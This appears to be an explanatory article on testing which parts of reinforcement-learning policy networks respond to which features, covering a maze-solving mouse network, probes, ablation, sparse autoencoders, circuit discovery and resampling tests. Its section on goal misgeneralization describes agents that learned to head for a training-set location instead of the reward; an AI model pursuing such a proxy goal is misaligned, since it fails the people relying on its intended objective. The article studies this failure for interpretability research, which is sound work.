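# Testing which parts of a policy network respond to which internal features

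## What does it mean for part of a policy to respond to a feature?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that sets how likely an agent is to take each available action, given what it observes. A policy network is a neural network that implements such a rule. Policy networks play games, steer robot arms and move characters through simulated worlds. Their designers can usually measure how well they perform without knowing which internal computations produce the performance, so some researchers test which parts of a network respond to which aspects of the situation. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks and now deals mostly with language models.

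### From picture to action

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes, each with one piece of cheese. At every time step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the maze and returns five probabilities, one each for moving up, right, down and left, and one for doing nothing. The program picks an action according to those probabilities, carries it out, and gives the network the next picture. A full run of this loop, from the first picture to the last, is called a rollout.

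The maze network has 15 convolutional layers between the picture and the probabilities. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across its input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The weights are fixed after training, but the numbers the layers compute from a picture, called activations, differ from picture to picture. Because a layer applies the same weights at every position, its results keep the layout of the picture. Each grid of results is called a channel. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. In channel 55, the positive activations are roughly where the cheese is in the maze, and they move when the cheese moves.

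The last layer produces one score s for each action, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | x) = exp(s_a) / Σ_b exp(s_b)

Here x is the picture, a is the action in question, and the sum runs over all five actions b. If "up" scores 2, "right" scores 1 and the other three score 0, the mouse goes up about 56% of the time, goes right about 21% of the time, and takes each remaining action about 8% of the time.

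Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze networks of this kind by reward. The network starts with arbitrary weights, so the mouse moves aimlessly at first. Whenever it reaches the cheese, the program records a reward of +10 and ends the episode. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more probable, and it repeats this over 200 million time steps in 100,000 generated mazes. The reward depends only on where the mouse ends up, so any internal computation that brings it to the cheese in the training mazes earns the same +10.

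### Alike in training, different afterwards

In one version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. A policy that heads for cheese and a policy that heads for the top right corner would therefore take the same steps and collect the same reward in every maze. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the cheese to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes.

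Goal misgeneralization, a term adopted from Rohin Shah and colleagues, occurs when an agent in a new setting acts capably but earns little of the reward R it was trained on, as though it were pursuing some other reward R′. According to *CoinRun* (2023), the agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ in both the training environments and the new ones, while a maximiser of R would behave the same way only in the training environments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, where the policy is incompetent in the new setting.

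In a maze, moving the cheese exposes the problem without any need to look inside the network, and the remedy can be a small change to training. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level, behaviour improved greatly once 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. But somebody has to suspect that the agent is heading for the corner, or the right-hand end, before building a test that separates that location from the reward. Behaviour also tends to fit several descriptions. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first reading. Evidence from inside the network can rule out some of these descriptions if it shows what the choice of action depends on.

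### Which part, which feature, which test

A researcher who asks "Does this part respond to the cheese?" must decide which parts of the network are candidates, which property of the situation to hold fixed while the rest varies, and what result would count as a response.

A part of the network, or component, can be a whole layer, a single channel, or a direction in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "feature" for a structure in the activations that corresponds to some concept. Here, the word means a property of the situation itself, such as where the cheese is or how far the mouse is from it, whether or not the network represents that property. The feature needs to be chosen carefully because "the cheese is at this square" and "the cheese is to the right of the mouse" are different features, and a component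 may respond to only one of them.

Holding a feature fixed has a simple formal expression. Write z(x) for the feature on input x, and h(x) for the internal state on that input, meaning the activations of whichever component is under study. The invariant region for a particular setting v of the feature is

R_z(v) = {h(x) : z(x) = v}

The invariant region is the set of all internal states that the network reaches when the feature equals v and everything else about the input varies. Suppose the feature z is the location of the cheese and v is a square near the middle of the maze. If we record the 256 activations of channel 55 for every maze with cheese on that square, whatever the walls look like and wherever the mouse stands, the resulting points form the invariant region. If channel 55 depended only on the location of the cheese, the region would be a single point. If the channel did not depend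 on the cheese, and the walls and the mouse varied in the same way for every cheese square, the regions for different squares would be the same.

The region depends on which inputs the researcher includes. If they include only training mazes, where the cheese is always in the corner, the region for a square in the middle is empty. Filling it requires mazes unlike those in training, and the network may behave oddly on them.

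An earlier paper, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019), similarly groups states, treating two as equivalent if they have the same expected reward and lead to equivalent futures. In its example of a robot washing dishes, new kitchen wallpaper changes nothing relevant to the task, so the kitchens with the old and new wallpaper belong to the same class. An invariant region is instead defined by a feature the researcher picks, which need not be related to reward. The researcher could pick the colour of the wallpaper if they suspect that the robot's policy depends on it.

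### Present in the activations, or used by the policy

The most common way to look for a feature is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. Some function can recover the feature exactly from the internal state if, and only if, the invariant regions for different settings of the feature do not overlap. A probe can therefore only provide information about where the states lie. The policy uses the feature only if the later layers turn states from different regions into different actions, which a probe does not test.

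An activation can correlate perfectly with a policy's behaviour without having any causal effect on it. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is 1 when the cheese is to the mouse's right and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the top right corner is to the mouse's right and 0 otherwise. The later layers give "right" a score of 4 times the second activation, give every other action a score of 0, and don't use the first activation. A probe on the first activation predicts without error whether the cheese is to the right. As long as the cheese is in the corner, the two activations are equal, so the first also predicts the mouse's moves as well as the second does. But changing the first from 1 to 0 doesn't change the action probabilities, while changing the second from 1 to 0 lowers the probability of going right from 93% to 20%.

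Real networks do carry information that their task does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When random embeddings were used instead, accuracy in a similar comparison fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

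In a more recent study of robot policies, *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Probes could recover the newly named object from the activations, but the robot went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, depending on the policy.

Finding out whether a policy uses a feature requires an intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to replace a component's activations while the network processes an input and observe the effect on its output. Taking the replacement from another input is called resampling, and removing the component's contribution is called ablation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation on a language model that answers true or false. They split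 the activations into many learned directions and removed sets of equal size. Removing directions on which both a truth probe and the model's answer depended flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for directions that mattered chiefly to the probe and 1% for random ones. When they chose the directions on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the order held but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

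*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence by the question it can answer, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation can show that channel 55 varies with the cheese. Intervention can show that changing channel 55 changes the mouse's moves on average over the mazes tested. A third kind of claim is about a single case, for example that the mouse would have turned left at a particular junction in a particular maze if channel 55 had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself support the next.

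Interventions can also mislead. An effect shows that a component matters, but not what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these causal relevance and causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In their example, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream. The absence of an effect can mislead too because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network may preserve the behaviour after the first is gone.

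### How far an effect reaches, and what "value" means

A component that affects behaviour need not affect all of it. One channel might matter only at junctions, or only when the cheese is near, or only for the choice between up and right. Causal scope is the range of situations, actions and time steps over which intervening on a component changes what the policy does. It is not a settled term. Its nearest named relative is what Barez and colleagues call behavioural coverage, the fraction of inputs on which an intervention has at least some minimum effect τ:

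Coverage(S, B) = E_{x∼B} [ 1(|s(S, x)| ≥ τ) ]

S is the set of components, B is the collection of inputs that represents the behaviour, and s(S, x) is the effect of the intervention on input x. The bracket equals 1 if the effect is large enough and 0 otherwise. A channel that matters at every junction and nowhere else could have a coverage of 0.3, and so could one that matters in a scattered 30% of positions. Causal scope distinguishes these cases because it records where the effects occur as well as how many there are. Coverage and causal scope both depend on the inputs tried. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes that dependence explicit by treating a reported effect as an average over a stated population of intervention tests.

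Once an intervention sends the mouse down a different corridor, every later picture the network receives also differs. Comparing whole rollouts therefore measures the component's direct effect plus everything that follows from the first changed step. The direct effect can be isolated by comparing action probabilities on identical pictures.

In this field, "value" commonly means either the number a researcher sets an activation to or the total reward an agent can still expect from its current position. From here on, "value" refers only to expected reward, and we use "number" for activations and "setting" for features. A value estimate is a network's prediction of that reward, which many training methods require it to produce alongside the action probabilities.

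Value sensitivity is how much the chosen action changes when an intervention alters the value estimate or the representation behind it. This term also has no settled meaning. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) uses "policy-value sensitivity" to analyse how to select the best of several candidate policies. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) uses the sensitivity of a value function to mean its derivative, which measures how the values change rather than how actions react to them. In the sense used here, a network could predict its future reward accurately in every maze and still have zero value sensitivity if none of its action scores depended on the prediction.

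## How can a policy be divided into parts?

Before testing whether part of a policy network responds to the cheese, a researcher has to decide what counts as a part. Some candidates, such as layers and channels, come from the architecture. Others have to be calculated, such as a direction in the activations, a set of connections, or a piece of a weight matrix. A poor choice can hide a real response. If the network spreads the location of the cheese over twenty channels that also carry other information, testing them one at a time may show only a weak effect in each.

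### Layers, channels and single neurons

Layers, channels, and neurons (the single activations in layers that have no map-like layout) are easy to identify because the network's designers defined them. Treating one of these units as a component assumes that it learned a separate function during training, which training doesn't require. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a + b and a − b, where a is the cheese's distance from the left edge of the maze and b is the mouse's. Later layers can recover a by averaging the two neurons, but each neuron varies with both features, so setting either neuron to zero disturbs the information about both.

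A whole layer has the opposite problem. In a network whose layers form a single chain, replacing all of one layer's activations with those from another input produces the output for that other input. The replacement always has its full effect, so it cannot show which feature mattered.

Single neurons have still proved useful for steering policies. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, looked for such neurons in policies that control simulated robots and cars. They took the idea from neuroscience, where electrically stimulating different areas of a primate's motor cortex evokes different movements. They ran each trained policy for several episodes and recorded the activity of every hidden neuron at every time step, along with measurements of the agent's movement, such as its speed and rate of turning.

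They then matched each measurement to a neuron by frequency. A short-time Fourier transform cuts a recording into overlapping windows (here 64 time steps long, starting 16 steps apart) and computes how strong each frequency is in each window. For a measurement s, the chosen neuron is

n*(s) = argmin_n (1/N) Σ_i D_i(n, s)

where D_i(n, s) is the distance between the frequency profiles of neuron n and measurement s in episode i, and N is the number of episodes. To change the movement, a person clamps the chosen neuron at

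v = c · ρ, with ρ = 1 − |2p|/π

Here p is the average phase difference between the neuron and the measurement at their shared dominant frequency. If the two rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If one peaks when the other is at its lowest, p is π and ρ is −1, so the person has to push the neuron in the opposite direction. People usually choose the size c by trial and error.

Cassie, a two-legged robot trained only to move forward, could be made to crouch, walk on tiptoe and do a back flip. The back flip used three neurons, which were matched to height, pitch and knee force. In the driving task, Li and colleagues trained policies in 50 traffic scenes and tested them in 20 harder ones. The policies did poorly on their own, but when a person steered them by clamping neurons, the success rate was 95%, with almost no safety violations.

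Clamping a neuron and getting the expected movement is good evidence that the neuron affects that movement. The 95% figure is weaker evidence about the neurons, because the person was also watching the road. The matching procedure also returns one neuron for every measurement, whether or not the policy concentrates control in one place. In a walking robot, many neurons and joints share the rhythm of the gait, so a close match in frequency is weak evidence of control without an intervention. The measurements describe the agent's own motion, so the method can find neurons that control what the policy does, but it doesn't show which neurons respond to a feature of the surroundings, such as an obstacle ahead.

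### Directions

In the two-neuron example, neither neuron isolates the cheese, but their average equals a, the cheese's distance from the left edge. A direction generalises this average by assigning a weight to every activation in a layer. The weighted sum gives the layer's position along that direction. In the example, both weights are ½.

The weights of a linear probe trained on labelled examples give a direction for a feature. Subtracting the activations on two inputs that differ only in the feature also gives one. With a = 3 and b = 2, the two neurons have activations of 5 and 1. Moving the cheese one square to the right changes these to 6 and 2, a difference of (1, 1). This difference would be the same wherever the mouse stood, so adding it to the layer as a steering vector should have the same effect as moving the cheese.

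A fixed vector works in that example only because the example is linear. If a neuron held a × b instead, moving the cheese one square would change it by b, which depends on where the mouse is. In practice, researchers average the difference over many pairs and hope that whatever depends on the rest of the scene cancels out. They also have to choose the pairs carefully, because deleting the cheese from a picture of a maze changes the location of the goal, the route to it and the presence of a yellow patch, and the difference vector contains all of these changes.

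A probe can also find the wrong direction if two features always coincide in its examples, as the cheese and the top right corner did in the training mazes. Researchers have used subtraction on the maze-solving policy and probes on the robot policies that Jiang and colleagues studied. They can also find directions without first naming a feature. Principal component analysis picks the directions along which activations vary most, on the assumption that large variation marks something important.

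### Sparse autoencoders

A layer with 100 activations has at most 100 independent directions, but a network may represent many more than 100 features. It can do so by giving them overlapping directions, and the overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without labels. It rewrites the layer's activations h as a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from the list:

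f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a learned direction, and the matching entry of f sets how much of it to add. Training adjusts W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many directions at once. A larger λ leads to fewer directions and larger reconstruction errors. Training also has to limit the length of the columns of W_d, since otherwise it could shrink the second term by scaling f down and W_d up. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of f.

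The autoencoder's training objective doesn't include the policy's actions, so a direction can help reconstruct the activations without affecting the policy, and a small reconstruction error can remove information the policy needs. The method also assumes that a description with few active directions picks out meaningful ones. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can fail, including directions that never become active, duplicate directions, and results that change with the random seed used in training. Another is splitting, where one broad direction breaks up into several narrower ones as the autoencoder gets bigger. In a maze network, "cheese nearby" might become "cheese nearby in a dead end" and "cheese nearby in an open corridor", and the researcher would have no obvious reason to prefer the broad direction or the narrower ones.

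Most sparse autoencoders have been built for language models, though researchers have recently trained them on robot policies too.

### Circuits

Directions describe what a layer holds at one moment. A circuit is a set of components and the connections that carry information between them. Researchers usually find one by removing connections until only those a behaviour needs are left.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The researcher chooses a behaviour and a measure of how strongly the network shows it, draws the network as a graph of components and connections, and then removes connections while checking that the behaviour remains. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this work, has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 12 layers that process each position separately. A graph with these heads and layers as its components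 has about 32,000 connections.

To cut a connection, the researcher usually resamples the signal passing along it. Khadka scores the remaining circuit by its faithfulness:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full network's. KL_cut is the same quantity with every connection cut. Suppose the full policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, the circuit gives 70% and 30%, and cutting everything gives 50% and 50%. Then KL is about 0.026, KL_cut is about 0.193, and the faithfulness is 0.87.

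Testing 32,000 connections one by one is slow, so faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each connection, or train an adjustable weight for every connection. Khadka instead trained a second network by reinforcement learning to cut connections. On sentences where GPT-2 has to choose the right pronoun for a name, this second network found a circuit of 628 connections with a faithfulness of 0.997, which included all seven components that earlier researchers had identified. After a little more training on that task, it found a circuit of 390 connections with a faithfulness of 0.995, so which connections are included depends partly on when the search stops.

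High faithfulness may not identify the better circuit either. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size for the same behaviour, using four common search methods on four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well. They attribute this to cutting connections, which changes the inputs to the remaining components and makes them run under conditions that never occur in the intact network. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of this kind, the ranking reversed in 96.

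A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on what replaces the parts left out. For a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit by swapping some of its connections. Faithfulness scores ranked 4.4% of pairs wrongly when signals from other inputs filled the cut connections, and 53.4% when zeros did. The measure they used to judge these rankings isn't neutral, because it also fills the rest of the network with signals from other inputs. Some of the disagreement arises because one score compares whole probability distributions and the other compares final answers. Still, anyone reporting a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 needs to say what replaced the missing parts.

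### A circuit in the DreamerV3 agent

Most work on circuits concerns language models, but DreamerV3 is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. It learns a model of its environment and then improves its behaviour on imagined runs inside that model. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out how it works. An encoder compresses each observation into a short description z, and a recurrent network keeps a running memory h:

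h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here, a is the action and t is the time step. Other modules use h and z to predict rewards, whether the episode will continue, and what the agent will observe. Events from many steps ago can affect the current action through h.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) used a differentiable search, guided by gradients, to look for the parameters that store and use this memory. Such methods usually replace each yes-or-no decision about what to keep with a number between 0 and 1, train those numbers to preserve performance while keeping as little as possible, and round them at the end. The smallest circuits kept full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters. Sobotka then used the circuits to choose which parameters to edit, and the edits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

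The circuits appeared early in training, and applying one as a mask to an undertrained agent improved its performance. This complicates the 0.16% figure. Since removing parameters can improve a network, a masked network that performs well doesn't prove that the complete agent relied on the same few parameters. The successful edits are better evidence, because they show that changing those parameters changes what the agent does.

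### Pieces of the weights

Probes, difference vectors and sparse autoencoders divide the activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the network's computations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights, which perform those computations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and applies it to a small language model.

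The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ that training keeps small:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

U_c and V_c are lists of numbers. When activations h reach the matrix, subcomponent c calculates the number V_c · h and multiplies U_c by it. It therefore reads the activations along the direction V_c and writes its result along the direction U_c. In a maze network, one subcomponent might read how far the cheese is to the right and raise the score for going right, while another might detect a wall above and lower the score for going up.

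Any matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further requirements to choose between them. One requirement is that only a few subcomponents should be needed for each input. A second network predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input, where 0 means the subcomponent can be removed without affecting the output and 1 means it must be kept. Training pushes these values down by penalising the sum of |g_c|^p, where p is a positive constant.

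Left alone, that penalty would declare everything unimportant. A second requirement prevents this. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m_c, called a mask, which can lie anywhere between g_c and 1, and runs the network with the altered matrix

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

The output has to stay close to the original for every permitted choice of masks. The mask on the remainder, m_Δ, can take any value between 0 and 1, because the remainder should never be needed.

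Every choice matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose that in some maze one subcomponent adds 3 to the score for "up" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would accept both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the score by 3, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important on that input. The same rule discourages splitting, because a redundant narrow subcomponent would spoil the output whenever its mask happened to be switched on.

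Trying every combination of subcomponents is impossible, so the method draws some masks at random and uses gradients to search for others that do as much damage as possible. It then trains the subcomponents and their importances to limit the damage from both kinds of mask. It also penalises subcomponents that matter on many inputs, so that two unrelated mechanisms don't end up in the same subcomponent.

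Bushnaq and colleagues divided the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ever mattered. On average, 205 were active at each position in the text. Runs that started with between half and four times as many subcomponents ended up using about the same number, so starting with more does not seem to cause more splitting.

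The subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour only in part. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71. The error was 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on and the remainder dropped, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.99 with the predicted importances used as masks. The original model had reached an error of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million learned features. When it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as it had after 10% of its training. The comparison is rough because the models are very different.

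The requirement that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination held only against weak attacks. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but these results mean that pieces labeled "unimportant" are unimportant under the masks the method tried, not under every mask it allows.

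Some individual subcomponents passed more direct tests. Several attention heads in the second layer attend to recent words. Ablating one subcomponent greatly reduced this attention across heads, while ablating most others in the same matrix made little difference. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes editing a subcomponent that detects the eyes of an emoticon. After the edit, the model completed every emoticon with an "o", a shocked mouth. The side effects were about as small as with ordinary retraining, though retraining still did somewhat better.

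The method doesn't depend on a particular architecture, so it could be applied to a maze-solving or robot policy. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have tested it on toy models and language models.

### Action probabilities at each layer

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy network. It observes the text so far, and each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) read a separate policy out of every layer of the model.

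Their method relies on how language models are built. Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations, and after the last layer a matrix E turns the total into a score for every token. Nothing prevents a researcher from applying E early. With H_l for the running total after layer l, the policy at that layer is

π_l = softmax(H_l Eᵀ)

where softmax is the same formula that turned the maze network's five scores into probabilities. Replacing H_l with what a single module added gives a policy for that module alone.

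Tan and colleagues measured how undecided each of these policies was by its entropy, −Σ_a π(a) log π(a). For the mouse that goes up 56% of the time, right 21% and takes the other three actions 8% each, the entropy is 1.24. It would be 1.61 if all five actions were equally likely, and 0 if one were certain. In every language model they examined, entropy started high and fell close to zero by the top layer. The fall was gradual in Alibaba's Qwen models, but in Meta's Llama models it happened abruptly in the last three layers.

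Tan and colleagues interpret the high entropy of early layers as exploration. A simpler explanation is that early layers don't yet store information in a form that E can read. The model never chooses an action from these early policies, so training doesn't have to make them sensible. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar readout to Qwen3.5-27B to trace how previously seen instructions make a wrong action more likely. The effect was weak through much of the network and grew mainly in the final layers, but the paper warns that a weak early readout doesn't show that the information is absent.

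Training that targets a layer can improve its readout. When Tan and colleagues rewarded the policy at layer 6 of a 36-layer Qwen model, the activations there became more like those near the top. Training this way for too long made the model worse at predicting text.

This shortcut doesn't work on the maze network because its layers differ in size, so the final layer can't take the earlier layers' activations as input. A researcher would instead have to train a separate probe at each layer to predict the action, and the usual doubts about probes would apply.

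### Which units find known mechanisms best?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing these units on language models. One of its circuit tests uses a model trained to contain a known circuit, and checks whether a method scores the connections inside the circuit above those outside. A perfect method gets 1, and random scores got 0.44. Gradient-based methods that score individual connections got between 0.71 and 0.81. Similar methods that score whole components got 0.30 and 0.62.

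Methods that select connections also did better than methods that select whole components on ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues measured the gap between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, the gap in Llama-3.1 was 0.00 for one of the best connection-based methods and at least 0.17 for the component-based methods. Part of that advantage comes from how circuit size is counted, because including a component adds all its outgoing connections to the total, even those the behaviour doesn't need.

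The other part of the benchmark tests which unit best isolates a particular variable. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 may track the carried 1, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If a unit holds the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues counted how often the answer changed as predicted. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1 in per cent, averaged over layers.

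| Unit | Letter of the correct answer | Position of the correct answer | Carried 1 | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the test | 90 | 78 | 52 | 69 |
| Neurons | 85 | 57 | 52 | 64 |
| Principal components | 49 | 65 | 47 | 65 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74 | 56 | 41 | 64 |
| All activations together | 74 | 49 | 35 | 52 |

Trained directions did best or tied for best on all four variables, but they had an advantage because they were trained to maximise this score. The researchers could only select from existing neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder features is fairer because both were selected in the same way, and the autoencoder features did no better. No unit did well on the carried 1, which could mean that the models don't add by carrying.

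Later entries scored higher. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method that applies a simple nonlinear function to the activations before choosing directions reached 84% for the continent, compared with 75% for ordinary trained directions on the same test set. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Adding a small network made the method more flexible but didn't improve its score for the continent, which was 83%.

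*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark that tests whether AI agents can explain what the components of a circuit do once someone has located them. Like MIB, it covers language models, so it is an open question whether trained directions would also beat single channels in a maze-solving or robot policy. The answer could differ because a convolutional channel has a spatial layout that a language model's neurons lack.

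## How do you test that a part responds to one feature and ignores the rest?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a channel in the maze network tracks the cheese. They can test this by replacing the channel's activations with its activations from other mazes. If the later layers use the channel only to locate the cheese, the mouse should behave the same way when the activations come from a maze with the cheese on the same square, and its behavior should change when they come from a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

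### The resampling test

Mini and colleagues ran this test on eleven channels that appeared to track the cheese. Researchers call the input that the network is processing the base, and the input that supplies the replacement activations the source. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on a base input and record the action probabilities.
2. Pick a source that has the same setting of the feature but otherwise varies freely, and record the component's activations on it.
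3. Run the network on the base again with the source's activations in place of the component's own, and record the new action probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a source that has a different setting of the feature.
5. Average the changes over many bases and sources.
6. Repeat everything with randomly chosen components of the same size.

The change in step 3 needs a measure. Write π(a | x; h(x′)) for the probability of action a on base x when the component has its activations from source x′. The total variation distance between the old and new probabilities is

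TV(x, x′) = ½ Σ_a |π(a | x; h(x′)) − π(a | x)|

This is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If the mouse went up 56% of the time and right 21%, and the swap reverses those two figures, the distance is 0.35. With z for the feature, the two averages are

D_same = E[ TV(x, x′) | z(x′) = z(x) ]

D_diff = E[ TV(x, x′) | z(x′) ≠ z(x) ]

A simpler measure is how often the most probable action changes:

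F_same = P( argmax_a π(a | x; h(x′)) ≠ argmax_a π(a | x) | z(x′) = z(x) )

F_diff is the same rate for sources with a different setting.

Mini and colleagues used slightly different conditions, comparing same-cheese sources with random mazes that could happen to have the cheese on the same square. That rarely matters when the cheese can be in hundreds of places, but if a feature has only two settings, half of the random sources share the base's setting, which halves the contrast.

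The reasoning depends on the invariant region, the set of states a component reaches when the feature has one setting and everything else varies. If the component affects the action only through the feature, all states in a region must be interchangeable:

π(a | x; h) = π(a | x; h′) for every action a, every base x, and every h and h′ in the same region

The component's state on the base is already in the region for the base's setting, so swapping in another state from that region should change nothing, and D_same should be zero. D_diff also has to be clearly larger than D_same, because D_same is zero for a component that the policy never uses, too. If the two are equal and well above zero, the component affects the action through something other than the feature. If both are near zero, the swap does nothing on the inputs tried, perhaps because other components carry the same information.

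The random components in step 6 show how much any swap of that size disturbs the network. This control has a weakness because people tend to pick components that strongly affect the policy, whatever those components respond to. Mini and colleagues raise this concern about their own channels. Comparing D_same and D_diff for one component avoids the problem because the component's overall influence is the same in both conditions.

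The choice of sources can also bias the result. A square far from the start exists only in large mazes, so sources that share the base's cheese square tend to resemble it in size too. A channel that tracks maze size would then have a larger D_diff than D_same and could be mistaken for a cheese channel. To rule this out, the researcher can match the two groups of sources on size and anything else that correlates with the feature.

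### Cheese and wall colour

A network with two activations is small enough to work through by hand. Imagine a mouse that can only go left or right. Let c be +1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let w be +1 if the walls are red and −1 if they are blue. The network computes

h1 = c + 0.2w

h2 = w

P(right) = sigmoid(2h1 + 0.5h2), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the base has the cheese on the right and red walls, then c = w = +1, h1 is 1.2, h2 is 1, and P(right) is sigmoid(2.9), or 0.948. With only two actions, the total variation distance is the change in P(right).

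When the source has the cheese on the same side, red walls give h1 the value 1.2 again, so P(right) doesn't change, and blue walls give it 0.8, which lowers P(right) to 0.891. The average change is 0.028. When the source has the cheese on the left, h1 becomes −0.8 or −1.2, which lowers P(right) to 0.250 or 0.130, an average change of 0.758.

For h2, the source supplies a value of 1 if its walls are red and −1 if they are blue, regardless of where the cheese is. P(right) stays at 0.948 or falls to 0.870, so the average change is 0.039 in both conditions.

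| Component | Same cheese | Different cheese |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.028 | 0.758 |
| h2 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

So h2 affects the action but does not respond to the cheese, while h1 responds mostly to the cheese and slightly to wall colour. The pattern holds for other bases. Averaged over all four combinations of cheese and wall colour, the figures are 0.044 and 0.714 for h1, and 0.055 in both conditions for h2.

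Flip rates are a coarser measure. Every different-cheese swap of h1 reverses the more probable action, and no other swap does, so flip rates would not show the effect of wall colour. They also overstate small changes near a tie, because a move from 51% to 49% counts as a full flip.

The example also shows a weakness of resampling, which is that it can combine activations that no input produces together. When a blue-walled source supplies h1 = 0.8 while h2 stays at 1, each activation is normal on its own, but the two come from inputs with different wall colors. A network that uses a component only for the cheese on every real input might still react oddly to such a mixture, so a D_same somewhat above zero doesn't prove that the component carries other information in normal use.

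### Causal scrubbing

The resampling test checks one claim about one component. A fuller explanation of a network might be that one part finds the cheese, another finds the walls, a later part combines the two, and nothing else matters. Causal scrubbing, a method developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests such an explanation as a whole (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*). Researchers work out every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then make all of them at once.

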